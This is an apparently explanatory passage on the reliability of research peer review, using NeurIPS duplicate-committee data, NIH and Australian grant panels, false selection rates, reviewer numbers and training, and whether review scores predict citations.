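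Many of the split papers were close calls. Area chairs had marked some of their recommendations as ones that could go the other way. If papers count as agreements when switching a marked recommendation would have made the committees match, the split rate falls to 16.0 percent. The organizers later showed the chairs of split papers what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee had been right. But for 24 papers, one committee unanimously favored acceptance and the other unanimously favored rejection. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

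The experiment itself may have increased the disagreement, because authors had to answer two sets of reviews and some put their effort into the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers, they commented only on that copy. This uneven effort may be why committees accepted 22.7 percent of the duplicated papers but 25.8 percent of the others.

The 2021 data also show whether committees agree more after discussion, with a much larger sample than the NIH panels provided. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and at 0.586 afterwards, so agreement barely increased.

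Cortes and Lawrence estimated from the 2014 scores that, after removing each reviewer's leniency, half of the variance was common to all the reviewers of a paper. If the other half were independent error, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula, but they correlated at 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, so that some of the variance that seemed common to all reviewers was shared only within a committee.

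### Why a more selective process is more arbitrary

NeurIPS selects some accepted papers for talks ("orals") or "spotlights", and the rest only get a poster. Suppose it had accepted only the orals and spotlights. One committee would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. The split rate would have looked excellent, at about 5 percent, because both committees would have rejected nearly everything. But on average, each committee would have rejected 89 percent of the papers the other accepted.

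Beygelzimer and colleagues also moved the acceptance line by smaller amounts, using the area chairs' notes about which decisions could change. The last column below, which is calculated separately, gives the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other would reject if both committees' average scores followed bell curves with the measured correlation of 0.586 and each committee accepted its top-scoring papers.

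| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Fail a rerun | Fail with a weighted coin | Fail, calculated from the score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 74% |
| All accepted, minus the doubtful posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 55% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 49% |
| Actual decisions, plus the near misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 40% |

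The calculation comes close to the real result at the actual acceptance rate, and it shows why the failure rate rises as the acceptance rate falls. A paper with a very high score is usually good, but it has usually also been lucky with its reviewers, and that luck doesn't carry over to a second committee. At an acceptance rate of 22.7 percent, the cutoff is 0.75 standard deviations above the average. Accepted papers average 1.33, and a second committee would give them an average of 0.586 × 1.33 = 0.78. That is just above the cutoff, so about half would get in again. At 3.1 percent, the cutoff rises to 1.87 and accepted papers average 2.26. A second committee would give them an average of only 1.32, so most would be rejected.

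This doesn't explain everything, since the actual failure rate for orals and spotlights was 89 percent rather than 74. The numbers are small, so the difference could be chance, but it may also arise because committees pick these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this may be a more subjective judgment than scoring a paper.

Accepting more papers than NeurIPS did would not have made the committees much more consistent relative to chance. They still did 35 percent better than chance with the near misses included, but only 8 percent better when the selection was limited to orals and spotlights. Inconsistency is therefore a bigger concern for a funder that can pay for one proposal in ten than for a conference that accepts one paper in four, even if the funder's reviewers are just as good.

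### Simulated panels in Australia

Simulating a second panel costs less than convening one. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) simulated panels for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which had funded 620 of them (23 percent) in 2009. Panels of seven to thirteen members had scored the proposals, and the average score determined which were funded. To imitate a slightly different panel, the researchers drew scores at random from the real ones, so that some members' scores counted twice and others' not at all. They then ranked the proposals again, and repeated the process many times.

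Only 9 percent of the proposals were funded every time, while 61 percent never were and 29 percent sometimes were. Of the 620 proposals that had actually been funded, 59 percent sometimes missed out. Panels differed a great deal in how stable their rankings were. In the least stable panel, a single proposal's rank ranged from fifth best to last.

The 59 percent isn't directly comparable to the 50.6 percent from NeurIPS, because it counts a proposal as "sometimes" losing even if it lost in just one of the simulated panels. A typical rerun would therefore replace fewer than 59 percent of the winners. But resampling can't reproduce everything that would differ in a real second panel. The members had all heard the same two spokespeople present each proposal, and any influence this had on them remains in every simulated panel. Graves and colleagues expected two real panels to disagree more than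 their simulated ones did.

They also found that larger panels gave more stable results. Expanding panels to eleven members would cost about A$18,500 for each additional proposal that fell clearly above or below the funding line. They thought this was probably worthwhile because it was only 3 percent of the average grant. Applicants bore most of the cost of the process anyway, spending a median of 22 working days on each proposal.

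Graves and colleagues proposed giving the same applications to two real panels. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that the Australian council later ran a randomized trial with two independent panels for its early-career fellowships, and that using two panels made decisions more reliable. The review gives no reversal rate.

### Applicants against a panel

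*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Germany that compared two ways of judging the same proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private funder, received 140 proposals in 2024 for a program in the humanities and social sciences. In the usual process, staff removed half of the proposals, two panel members scored each of the rest, and the panel discussed 42 of them and recommended eleven. In the other process, applicants each reviewed four or five of the other applicants' proposals, so that every proposal got about ten reviews. Each proposal's highest and lowest scores were dropped, and the ten proposals with the best average won.

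The two lists had three proposals in common, which is better than the average of 0.8 expected by chance, but not by much. The applicants agreed more with the staff and panel about which proposals deserved a serious look. Nine of the applicants' ten winners had survived the staff's first cut, compared with five expected by chance, and eight had reached the panel's discussion, compared with three. As with the NIH applications, the judges found it easier to recognize plausible candidates than to choose among them.

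Some of the difference is systematic. Interviews suggested that panel members may have cared more about feasibility and method, and applicants more about the originality of the idea. To isolate the effect of the particular reviewers, Butters and colleagues resampled the applicants' reviews 500 times, much as Graves and colleagues had done. On average, 5.5 of the ten winners still won. No proposal won in all 500 runs, which also shows that "always funded" is a strict test.

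For machine learning, Huang tried to estimate the split rate without another experiment. He fitted a statistical model to public scores from ICLR, another large conference in the field, and used it to simulate two committees for each paper. The simulated committees split on 20 to 25 percent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. These estimates may be somewhat low. When he checked the model against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave a split rate of 21.9 percent, while the real committees had split on 26.6 percent of papers.

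*APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models disagreed with each other less than the human committees at NeurIPS did, particularly when the models came from the same family. This doesn't show that the models made better decisions, since similar models may share errors.

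## How many wrong choices follow, and do more reviewers or training help?

When two panels disagree about an application, at least one is wrong, but repeating the review can't show which. Bartoš and Martinková found a way to estimate how often a single panel is wrong without knowing the true quality of any application. They calculate that about 40 percent of NIH applications with winning scores are not among the best.

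### From reliability to wrong awards

If a funder can pay for 374 applications, the ones that deserve the money are, on their definition, the 374 with the highest true quality. The *false selection rate* is the share of the chosen applications that are not in this group. (Bartoš and Martinková call it the "false positive rate", a term that usually means something else: the share of undeserving cases that get through.)

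They start from the simple model of scores and add the assumption that quality and error both follow bell curves. The false selection rate then depends on only two numbers, the mean-score ICC and the share of applications selected. Their NIH example uses the 2,076 R01 applications that Erosheva and colleagues had analyzed, and it goes as follows:

1. The single-reviewer ICC is 0.34, and each application has 2.79 reviewers on average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a mean-score ICC of 0.59.
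2. The correlation between the mean score and true quality is the square root of this, 0.77.
3. NIH selects 18 percent. On a bell curve, the top 18 percent starts 0.92 standard deviations above the average, so this is the cutoff for both scores and true quality.
4. With a correlation of 0.77, an application has a 10.85 percent chance of being above both cutoffs. With perfect scores the chance would be 18 percent, and with random scores 3.2 percent.
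5. The false selection rate is therefore (18 − 10.85)/18, or 0.40.

About 148 of the 374 awards go to the wrong applications. If NIH drew the winners by lot from all the applications, about 306 would. The estimated share of wrong awards at the 18 percent line is fairly precise (38 to 42 percent), but luck could move the share in any one competition between 33 and 47 percent.

Each wrong award also means that a deserving application went unfunded. These 148 applications are only 8.7 percent of the 1,702 that NIH turned down, so a rejection is far more likely to be correct than an award is. This is mostly because NIH has to reject the great majority of applications.

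By the same calculation, a second set of reviewers would reject 53 percent of the first set's winners, although only 40 percent of those winners were wrong choices. The rejection rate is higher because the second set also makes mistakes and rejects some winners that deserved their awards.

Across the funders that Bartoš and Martinková compared, the estimated rate of wrong choices ran from 18 percent to 75 percent. The lowest rate was for a set of NSF proposals that had more than four reviewers each and a success rate of about half. The highest was for a program reviewed by AIBS, with two reviewers per proposal and a success rate of 5 percent. Most of this gap comes from the success rates, not the reviewers. Random choice would have been wrong 49 percent of the time for the NSF proposals and 95 percent of the time for the AIBS program. When they compared the funders at equal success rates,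 the largest difference fell from 58 percentage points to 30.

### Why the real rate is probably higher

The 40 percent false selection rate is a lower bound because the method counts everything reviewers agree on as quality. If half of that agreement is a shared taste for fashionable topics, as in the earlier example, the correlation between NIH's mean scores and real merit falls from 0.77 to 0.54, and the false selection rate rises to 56 percent.

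Bartoš and Martinková also simulated what happens when the other assumptions fail. When reviewers differed in leniency and the funder selected only a few applications, the method made the selection look more accurate than it was, especially with few reviewers. It made the selection look less accurate than it was when a few applications were much better than the rest, since such applications are easier to pick out. They also warn against using the results to judge any agency, because funders do not decide by scores alone.

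### Most mistakes are near misses

Bartoš and Martinková point out that most of the errors are close to the funding line, where the application that wins is not much worse than the one that loses. A false selection rate of 40 percent therefore doesn't mean that NIH wastes 40 percent of its money.

In their model, about 94 of the 148 wrong awards go to applications whose true rank is between 375 and 748, which would have won if NIH had twice the money. About 32 more go to applications that rank lower but are still above average. Only about 22, or 6 percent of all awards, go to applications of below-average quality.

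A perfect panel's choices would be, on average, 1.46 standard deviations better in quality than the average application, and the real reviewers' choices are 1.12 better. The reviewers therefore achieve 77 percent of the possible gain in average quality, even though 40 percent of their choices are wrong.

This is reassuring only if the value of research roughly follows a bell curve. If a few projects are worth hundreds of ordinary ones, the panel mainly needs to fund those few, and the number of wrong awards is a poor measure of whether it does. Bartoš and Martinková suggest weighting each error by the harm it does, but this requires some idea of how valuable the rejected projects would have been.

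### More reviewers

The obvious remedy is to ask more people, so the table shows the method's results for the NIH case with different numbers of reviewers. The last column shows the results if half of what the reviewers agree on has nothing to do with merit.

| Reviewers per application | Mean-score ICC | False selection rate | Wrong awards out of 374 | False selection rate with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
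| 1 | 0.34 | 53% | 199 | 63% |
| 2.79 (actual) | 0.59 | 40% | 148 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 32% | 120 | 52% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 30% | 111 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 24% | 90 | 49% |
| 15 | 0.89 | 20% | 75 | 48% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 45% |

Halving the share of awards that go to the wrong applicants, from 40 to 20 percent, takes about 15 reviewers per application, more than five times as many as NIH uses. Even at the standard threshold for good reliability, an intraclass correlation of 0.75 for the mean score, three in ten awards go to the wrong applicants.

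If reviewers share errors, extra reviewers help much less. In the last column, going from 2.79 reviewers to 15 lowers the rate by only 8 percentage points, and no number of reviewers gets it below 45 percent. Averaging the scores of many AI judges is inexpensive, but it also helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

NIH is also a fairly favorable case, because it would reach 0.75 with six reviewers. The four Norwegian funders would need between 8 (the Cancer Society) and 14 (the Foundation Dam). Hesselberg and colleagues consider such numbers far beyond what most funders could manage.

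*Menage a Quoi?* (Snell 2015) cites a much larger estimate of 38,416 reviews per application. The standard formula gives this number if scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the funder wants to know the average to within 0.01 points, since (1.96/0.01)² = 38,416. With a margin of half a point, the same formula gives 16. No funder needs to know a score to a hundredth of a point, so the larger figure has little practical use.

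Snell himself concluded that five reviewers per application were enough, because the gains in consistency leveled off at four or five. He worked at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which had nine reviewers independently score each of 100 postdoctoral fellowship applications. He drew at random from these scores to simulate competitions with 1 to 21 reviewers per application, 10,000 times over, and checked how often one more reviewer changed the decisions.

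However, this test is lenient because the groups he compared shared all but one reviewer, so their decisions were bound to become more alike as the groups grew. Four reviewers will usually agree with the same four plus a fifth, but that doesn't show that they would agree with five new reviewers or that they are right. In the table above, each additional reviewer adds a little less benefit than the one before, with no sudden cutoff, so where to stop depends on how much time and money each review takes.

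### What the extra reviews would cost

In the NIH case, going from 2.79 to 6 reviewers would take about 6,660 more reviews and prevent about 37 wrong awards, or one for every 180 reviews. Reviewers surveyed in *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* (Schroter, Groves and Højgaard, 2010) most often said they spent four to six hours on a proposal, including any panel meetings. At five hours each, 180 reviews take 900 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Each corrected award replaces a project that narrowly didn't deserve to win with one that narrowly did, which raises quality by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

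Adding reviewers still costs little compared with the grants themselves. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils for *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*. Only 11 percent of the people they contacted responded, so their figures are approximate. They estimate that the application process costs 13 percent of the value of the grants, and that applicants bear 89 percent of this cost. Everything the reviewers, panels and funders do therefore costs about 1.4 percent of the grant money. Doubling the number of reviewers would cost at most another 1.4 percent and, in the NIH example, would raise the average quality of the winners from 1.12 to about 1.26 standard deviations above the average application, which looks worth the money if the scores are valid.

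Finding the reviewers is harder. In the current round at NIH, using six reviewers instead of three would require at least 105,000 more critiques. NSF is instead reducing the number of reviews. In December 2025 it lowered its minimum from three per full proposal to two, citing the growing demands on reviewers and the need to reduce backlogs. In some cases only one of the two reviewers has to come from outside the agency (McKenzie 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). With the reliability and success rate of the NIH example, going from three reviewers to two would raise the false selection rate from 39 to 44 percent.

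A funder can get more from the same number of reviews by concentrating them on the applications that are hard to decide. In Snell's simulations, the decisions that changed were mostly on applications near the funding line. When 15 percent of the 100 applications could be funded, most almost never were, whichever reviewers they got, so a fourth or fifth review of those adds little. Snell recommends settling the clear cases early and keeping the applications near the line for further review.

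The Foundation Dam gave extra reviews only to contested proposals. In 2017 and 2018, three reviewers read each proposal in its health program. Based on their scores, the foundation funded 12 percent immediately, rejected 62 percent, and sent the remaining quarter to three new reviewers. The contested proposals had six reviews each, while the average for all proposals was under four. Three reviewers can misjudge a proposal badly, so some of the early decisions will have been wrong, but most of the errors that more reviews could correct are in the middle group. Other funders accept that they can't rank the proposals in this group and draw lots among them.

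### Training reviewers to use the scale

Better reviews would save reviewers' time as well as reduce errors. If training raised NIH's single-reviewer ICC from 0.34 to 0.50, the false selection rate would fall from 40 to 31 percent with no extra reviews. Without that training, a funder would need between five and six reviewers per application to reach 31 percent.

One trial appears to show an even larger improvement. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch an 11-minute video or not. The video explained what each value on NIH's nine-point scale means and how small differences in scores affect funding, and it let viewers practice on short summaries of proposals. Everyone then scored four one-sentence descriptions. Those who had watched the video had an ICC of 0.89 and chose the correct score 74 percent of the time,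 compared with 0.61 and 35 percent for the others.

However, the participants scored only the four descriptions, which came word for word from NIH's scoring guide, and did not review any proposals. One description, for example, was of a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses, for which the right answer is 4. The study therefore tested whether people could remember which number belongs to which phrase a few minutes after a video had taught them. In a real review, the hard part is deciding whether a weakness is minor, but the descriptions already stated that. Sattler and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably a best case.

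The ICCs are also uncertain because reviewers scored only four descriptions. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.71 to 0.99 with the video and 0.32 to 0.96 without it. The correct scores ranged from 2 to 7, which made the descriptions much easier to tell apart than most real applications and raised the ICC in both groups.

The trial does show convincingly that many reviewers don't know the scale. Experience made no difference to accuracy, although the experienced participants had served on 19 panels on average and thought they knew the scale well. Untrained participants also scored the weaker proposals too generously. A training video like this one might reduce the inconsistency that Pier and colleagues found in how NIH reviewers turn weaknesses into scores.

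Training reviewers to use the rating scale is unlikely to reduce the rest of the disagreement. A reviewer who misreads the scale in the same way every time is consistently harsh or lenient, which explained very little of the disagreement in Norway. Reviewers who know what a 4 means can still disagree about whether a particular trial is too small.

### Telling reviewers how they compare

In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021), Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues ran a feedback trial with real proposals. They randomly divided 42 of the Foundation Dam's reviewers into two groups before the 2018 reviews. One group got two personal reports comparing each reviewer's average score and spread of scores with those of the whole committee. The second report arrived ten days before the deadline, while reviewers could still change their scores.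 The other group got one report with general information about the committee's scores from the year before.

The personal reports made no detectable difference to agreement on scores. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the group with personal reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the group with the general report. Agreement about whether proposals were eligible rose only in the general-report group, from 86 to 93 percent. The researchers could not explain this rise and suspected it was an artefact.

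Agreement did improve overall. The ICC for the average of three reviews rose from 0.33 in 2017 to 0.43 in 2018, equivalent to about 0.14 and 0.20 for a single reviewer. Both kinds of feedback may have helped, since even the general report showed reviewers how the committee had spread its scores. But the reviewers also had another year of experience, and the proposals were different. Both groups got feedback, so the trial can't separate these explanations. It was also small, and the two groups read different proposals, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the personal reports.

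Still, the result is not surprising. Reviewers who learn from a report that they score higher than their colleagues can become less lenient, but the report gives them no reason to rank the proposals differently.

Hesselberg and colleagues' 2023 Cochrane review of ten randomized trials, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, concludes that training may bring little or no improvement. It rates the evidence as low-certainty for the feedback trial and very low-certainty for the video trial. Hesselberg and colleagues now expect more from clearer criteria, structured review forms, worked examples of scores and more time per review, though they expect only incremental gains. Disagreement at the Norwegian funders fell by about 12 percent over ten years. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest better matching and calibration as possible reasons, but their data can't confirm this.

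Unlike averaging, training could in principle reduce shared error by teaching reviewers to notice flaws that most of them miss. Only one trial in the Cochrane review measured this directly. Among its 418 journal reviewers, those with training found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, and those without it found 2.7. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial of this kind at the *British Medical Journal*, in which the improvement did not seem to last.

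Even the trained reviewers missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. A second reader would probably help more than training. If each untrained reviewer finds 30 percent of the errors, and two reviewers don't tend to miss the same ones, together they will find 51 percent, or between four and five of the nine. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the second reader will mostly find errors the first already found. An editor or funder gets the benefit of a second reader only by reading both reports.

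## Do review scores predict which research turns out well?

Research with better review scores leads to more publications and citations on average, but the relationship is weak, and a score is a poor guide to how any single project will turn out. The relationship is also hard to test, because funders rarely pay for projects that reviewers rank low and researchers mostly have to measure a project's value by counting papers, citations and patents.

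### Two readings of the same NIH grants

The largest test covers 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Danielle Li and Leila Agha published it in *Science* in 2015, and Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints their paper with notes. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared these counts with the grant's review percentile, where lower is better.

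The table shows how much less a grant produced if its percentile was one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

| Grants compared | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Same review group, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also similar publication records | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also similar experience, past grants, institution and demographics | −7.3% | −14.8% |

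The later rows matter because NIH's reviewers know who the applicant is, and a panel that only rewarded famous scientists might pick productive projects without learning anything from the proposals. Most of the relationship between scores and citations remains in the last row, so Li and Agha conclude that reviewers add information that isn't in an applicant's record.

Scores were most informative among the best-rated grants. Grants with a percentile score one standard deviation worse produced 16 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 5 percent of their year, and 22 percent fewer in the most-cited 0.1 percent. But scores had no visible relationship with the number of papers in the least-cited fifth.

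*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because by then NIH seldom funded applications with worse scores. Within this group, percentiles explained only about 1 percent of the variance in citations. The more-cited half of the grants had an average percentile of 9.2, and the less-cited half had 9.9. If one grant were picked at random from each half, the more-cited one would have the better percentile about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 17 percent produced no citations at all.

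The two papers' numbers agree, although their conclusions sound contradictory. Fang and colleagues found that grants received 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point by which their score was worse. Percentiles in their sample have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so a grant one standard deviation worse had 54 fewer citations. That is 18 percent of 291, the average for all the grants in Li and Agha's data. The slope is slightly steeper than Li and Agha's, because the drop occurs over 5.6 points rather than 10. But citations also vary among grants with the same percentile, with a standard deviation of about 600. A difference of 54 against that spread is a correlation of 0.09, so percentile explains less than 1 percent of the variance in citations (0.09 squared).

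In *What does peer review know?*, a review of this literature, Clancy guesses that the papers differ because Fang and colleagues analyzed raw citation counts instead of their logarithms, which he prefers for such skewed data. That choice may affect some of the results, but it isn't needed to explain the arithmetic above.

Review scores are more useful for decisions about many grants than for choosing between two. If NIH compares one grant at the 5th percentile with one at the 15th, the expected gap of 96 citations is far smaller than the ordinary variation between grants. If it compares a thousand grants at each level, the average gap is more than three times its standard error. A funder with a large portfolio therefore gains from following the scores, but an applicant who just missed the funding line has little reason to think the winners' projects were better.

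Fang and colleagues also report that, beyond the 2nd percentile, grants did not differ significantly from those with slightly worse scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test would usually miss a true gap of 9.6 citations. With roughly 4,900 grants in each percentile point, the difference between two neighboring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. Their practical point still holds, because a funding line separates grants with neighboring scores. They propose a lottery among the top 20 percent.

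Other studies of grants also mostly find that review scores are weakly related to outcomes. Wang (2026) summarizes several in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. At NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, percentile scores were barely better than chance at identifying which of 6,873 grants would produce a paper in the top tenth by citations. Guthrie and colleagues (2018) systematically reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

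### The missing applications

All these studies compare funded grants only with other funded grants. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that the studies are therefore not valid tests of peer review. Both worked at the NIH center that runs most of the agency's reviews, so they had an interest in the answer, but their data support much of the argument. NIH funded 17.4 percent of the 39,337 new R01 applications in 2007 and 2008, and 97 percent of those funded had percentiles of 30 or better.

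This range restriction can make a strong correlation look weak. In an example from Lindner and Nakamura, trainee pilots' test scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13 percent with the best scores. The NIH figure of 0.09 also comes from a narrow band of good scores. A standard correction raises it to about 0.2 for the full range of applications, which is still low.

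The few poorly scored applications that NIH funds are also unusual. About 15 percent of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded if NIH had strictly followed the scores. Staff chose these because they saw promise in them, and often negotiated changes before releasing the money. The score still describes the original proposal, so a poor score followed by a good result may mean that staff chose well or that the applicant fixed the problem. This probably explains why, among the 1 percent of grants in Li and Agha's data with percentiles worse than 50, those with worse scores earned *more* citations.

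Staff selection makes reviewers look less accurate than they are, but NIH's budget cuts have the opposite effect. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH shortened projects and reduced budgets more when the score was worse. A project with less time and money will probably produce fewer papers, whatever its merit.

In 2009, a US economic stimulus law gave NIH money to fund applications it would normally have rejected. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim (2015) found that normally funded projects produced 13 percent more publications than stimulus-funded ones, and had a 7 percent chance of producing one of the most-cited papers, compared with 4 percent for stimulus-funded projects. However, Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference in citations per million dollars at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute between 458 grants above the usual funding cutoff and 165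 below it. The grants below the cutoff were smaller and shorter, which may explain why they can look worse per project but not per dollar.

Even the stimulus funded only the better-scoring proposals among those initially rejected. Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, and that nobody had done this. New Zealand's lottery creates a random comparison of funded and unfunded applicants, but only among proposals that had passed a first review.

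### What became of the NeurIPS papers

Rejected papers are easier to track than rejected proposals because many of them appear elsewhere. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for the papers submitted to it. They found all 414 papers presented at the conference and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. They used the logarithm of each citation count because a few papers get most of the citations.

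Among accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations was 0.05 (standard error 0.05), so they found no relationship. Among rejected papers, it was 0.22 (standard error 0.04). They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

They analyzed the two groups separately because acceptance itself brings a paper more readers. The correlation looks strong when all the papers are combined, but high-scoring papers would get more citations even if the scores were meaningless, because they are accepted more often.

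The difference between accepted and rejected papers is less clear than the study's conclusion suggests, because accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores. If the same relationship between scores and citations held for all submissions, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected three-quarters would imply, by a rough calculation, about 0.15 among the accepted quarter. The 95 percent confidence interval for the accepted papers runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, so scores may predict citations less well among them, but 414 papers are too few to be sure. The interval also includes 0.09, the correlation among NIH grants.

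Li and Agha found the reverse of Cortes and Lawrence's pattern, with scores separating excellent grants from good ones but not screening out papers that few people cite. Reviewers of plans and reviewers of finished papers may have different strengths. But Li and Agha didn't see the rejected applications, where most of the screening would probably show, so their result doesn't refute Cortes and Lawrence.

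NeurIPS decisions depended largely on the main score, but reviewers' answers to two other questions predicted citations better. One question asked whether the paper could have a major impact, and the answers correlated with citations at 0.16 among accepted papers. The other asked how confident reviewers were in their own review, and those answers correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects clear writing, which also helps a paper find readers.

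The scores also missed some very influential work. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Newer conferences

Most later work uses ICLR because it publishes its reviews of rejected papers, whereas NeurIPS publishes only the records of accepted ones (*Bias at the Borderline*, 2026). Wang studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which of them a conference should have accepted if it had a few more places. Wang measured citations as a percentile among submissions from the same year. Picking the rejected papers with the best average scores beat a lottery by 10.7 percentile points when the extra places equaled 1 percent of the number accepted, and by 6.6 points when they equaled 10 percent. The smaller gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

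Wang's result supports the NeurIPS finding that scores carry some information about rejected papers, and it is based on about eleven times as many papers. But Wang could find citation records for only 70 percent of them, and a rejected paper with good scores may also get into another conference sooner.

Wang mainly studied the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject. He simulated it by picking papers with one unusually high score, after adjusting for their average score. These did no better than papers chosen at random. On average, a lone reviewer's enthusiasm looked like random error, as the simple model of scores assumes. However, a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more selectively than in this simulation. Wang also did not test whether the rule finds more of the rare, exceptional papers.

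Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, report that authors can judge their own papers better than reviewers can. At ICML, another large machine learning conference, 1,342 authors ranked their own submissions in 2023. The researchers then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the papers and compared each author's best-ranked and worst-ranked papers:

| Papers compared | Average citations, higher | Average citations, lower |
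|---|---|---|
| Accepted, by author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted, by review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected, by author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected, by review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Neither difference by review score was statistically significant. But among accepted papers, much of the authors' advantage over reviewers may come from one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the same authors' other work. The comparison covers only 280 authors, so this paper alone adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it is in. If reviewers had scored it highest, and its authors' other papers had ordinary citation counts, the gap by review score would have been about 15 citations, slightly more than the gap by authors' ranking.

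The authors' advantage among rejected papers doesn't depend on that paper. Authors may know their work better, but they may also promote their favorites more. Wang found a relationship between scores and citations among rejected papers, as did Cortes and Lawrence, but Su and colleagues found little. Their sample was smaller, and they compared papers by the same author, which removes any effect of the author's reputation on citations.

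*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used chains of citations between ICLR papers to estimate how much each paper changed the field's later direction, and found that review scores did not predict this. The study suggests that reviewers select for rigor, immediate contribution and fit with the conference, and that papers with these qualities don't necessarily have long-run influence.

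### What medical journals turned down

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Of these, 808 were eventually published. Papers with worse reviews generally got fewer citations, and papers that editors rejected without review got fewer than those they sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers.

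This result is less damning than it sounds, because the journals accepted only 62 manuscripts, about 8 percent of those eventually published. If they had picked 62 of the published papers at random, they would have missed all 14 of the most-cited ones about a third of the time. The result therefore gives no sign that the journals could spot the very best papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them. It is still surprising, because publication in such prominent journals should have brought the accepted papers extra citations.

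The failure is also weak evidence about reviewers, because editors had rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them out for review. An editor may turn down an excellent paper because it doesn't suit the journal's readers. Editors make most of the decisions at other leading journals too. They rejected about 80 percent of submissions to *Science* before review, according to a 2026 University of Vermont release on more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*.

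The evidence on the medical reviewers' own scores is thin. Clancy reports a weak positive correlation between these scores and citations among 89 papers that were reviewed and rejected, and another among 40 accepted papers, though the second could easily be due to chance.

Larger studies of journals have more favorable results. Card and DellaVigna examined about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals in economics, a field where authors commonly post drafts before publication. According to Clancy, papers with better reviews got more citations, even among those the journals rejected. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology, compared rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them, which partly controls for the journal's prominence. The rejected manuscripts got about 40 percent as many citations as the median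 paper in the same journal.

### What do citations measure?

Researchers cite a paper for many reasons besides its quality. In *The predictive validity of peer review*, Benda and Engels (2011) explain that some scholars see a citation as acknowledging the use of somebody's work, while others think authors mainly cite papers that help persuade readers. Benda and Engels conclude that citation counts are unreliable for a single paper but informative for a large body of work, such as everything a funder supported.

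Lindner and Nakamura, who are more critical, argue that authors prefer to cite strong, positive results that support their case and neglect equally relevant studies with small or null effects. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have results that others could not reproduce. If reviewers gave an exciting but unsound study a low score, a test based on citations would count that as a mistake.

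Citation counts themselves can be inaccurate. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) collected citations for the same 123 papers twice, with the same 12-month cutoff. In the earlier collection, 57 percent of the papers had no citations, compared with 8 percent in the later one, because the database had not indexed much of the recent literature the first time. Such gaps are a particular problem for studies that follow papers for only a year or two.

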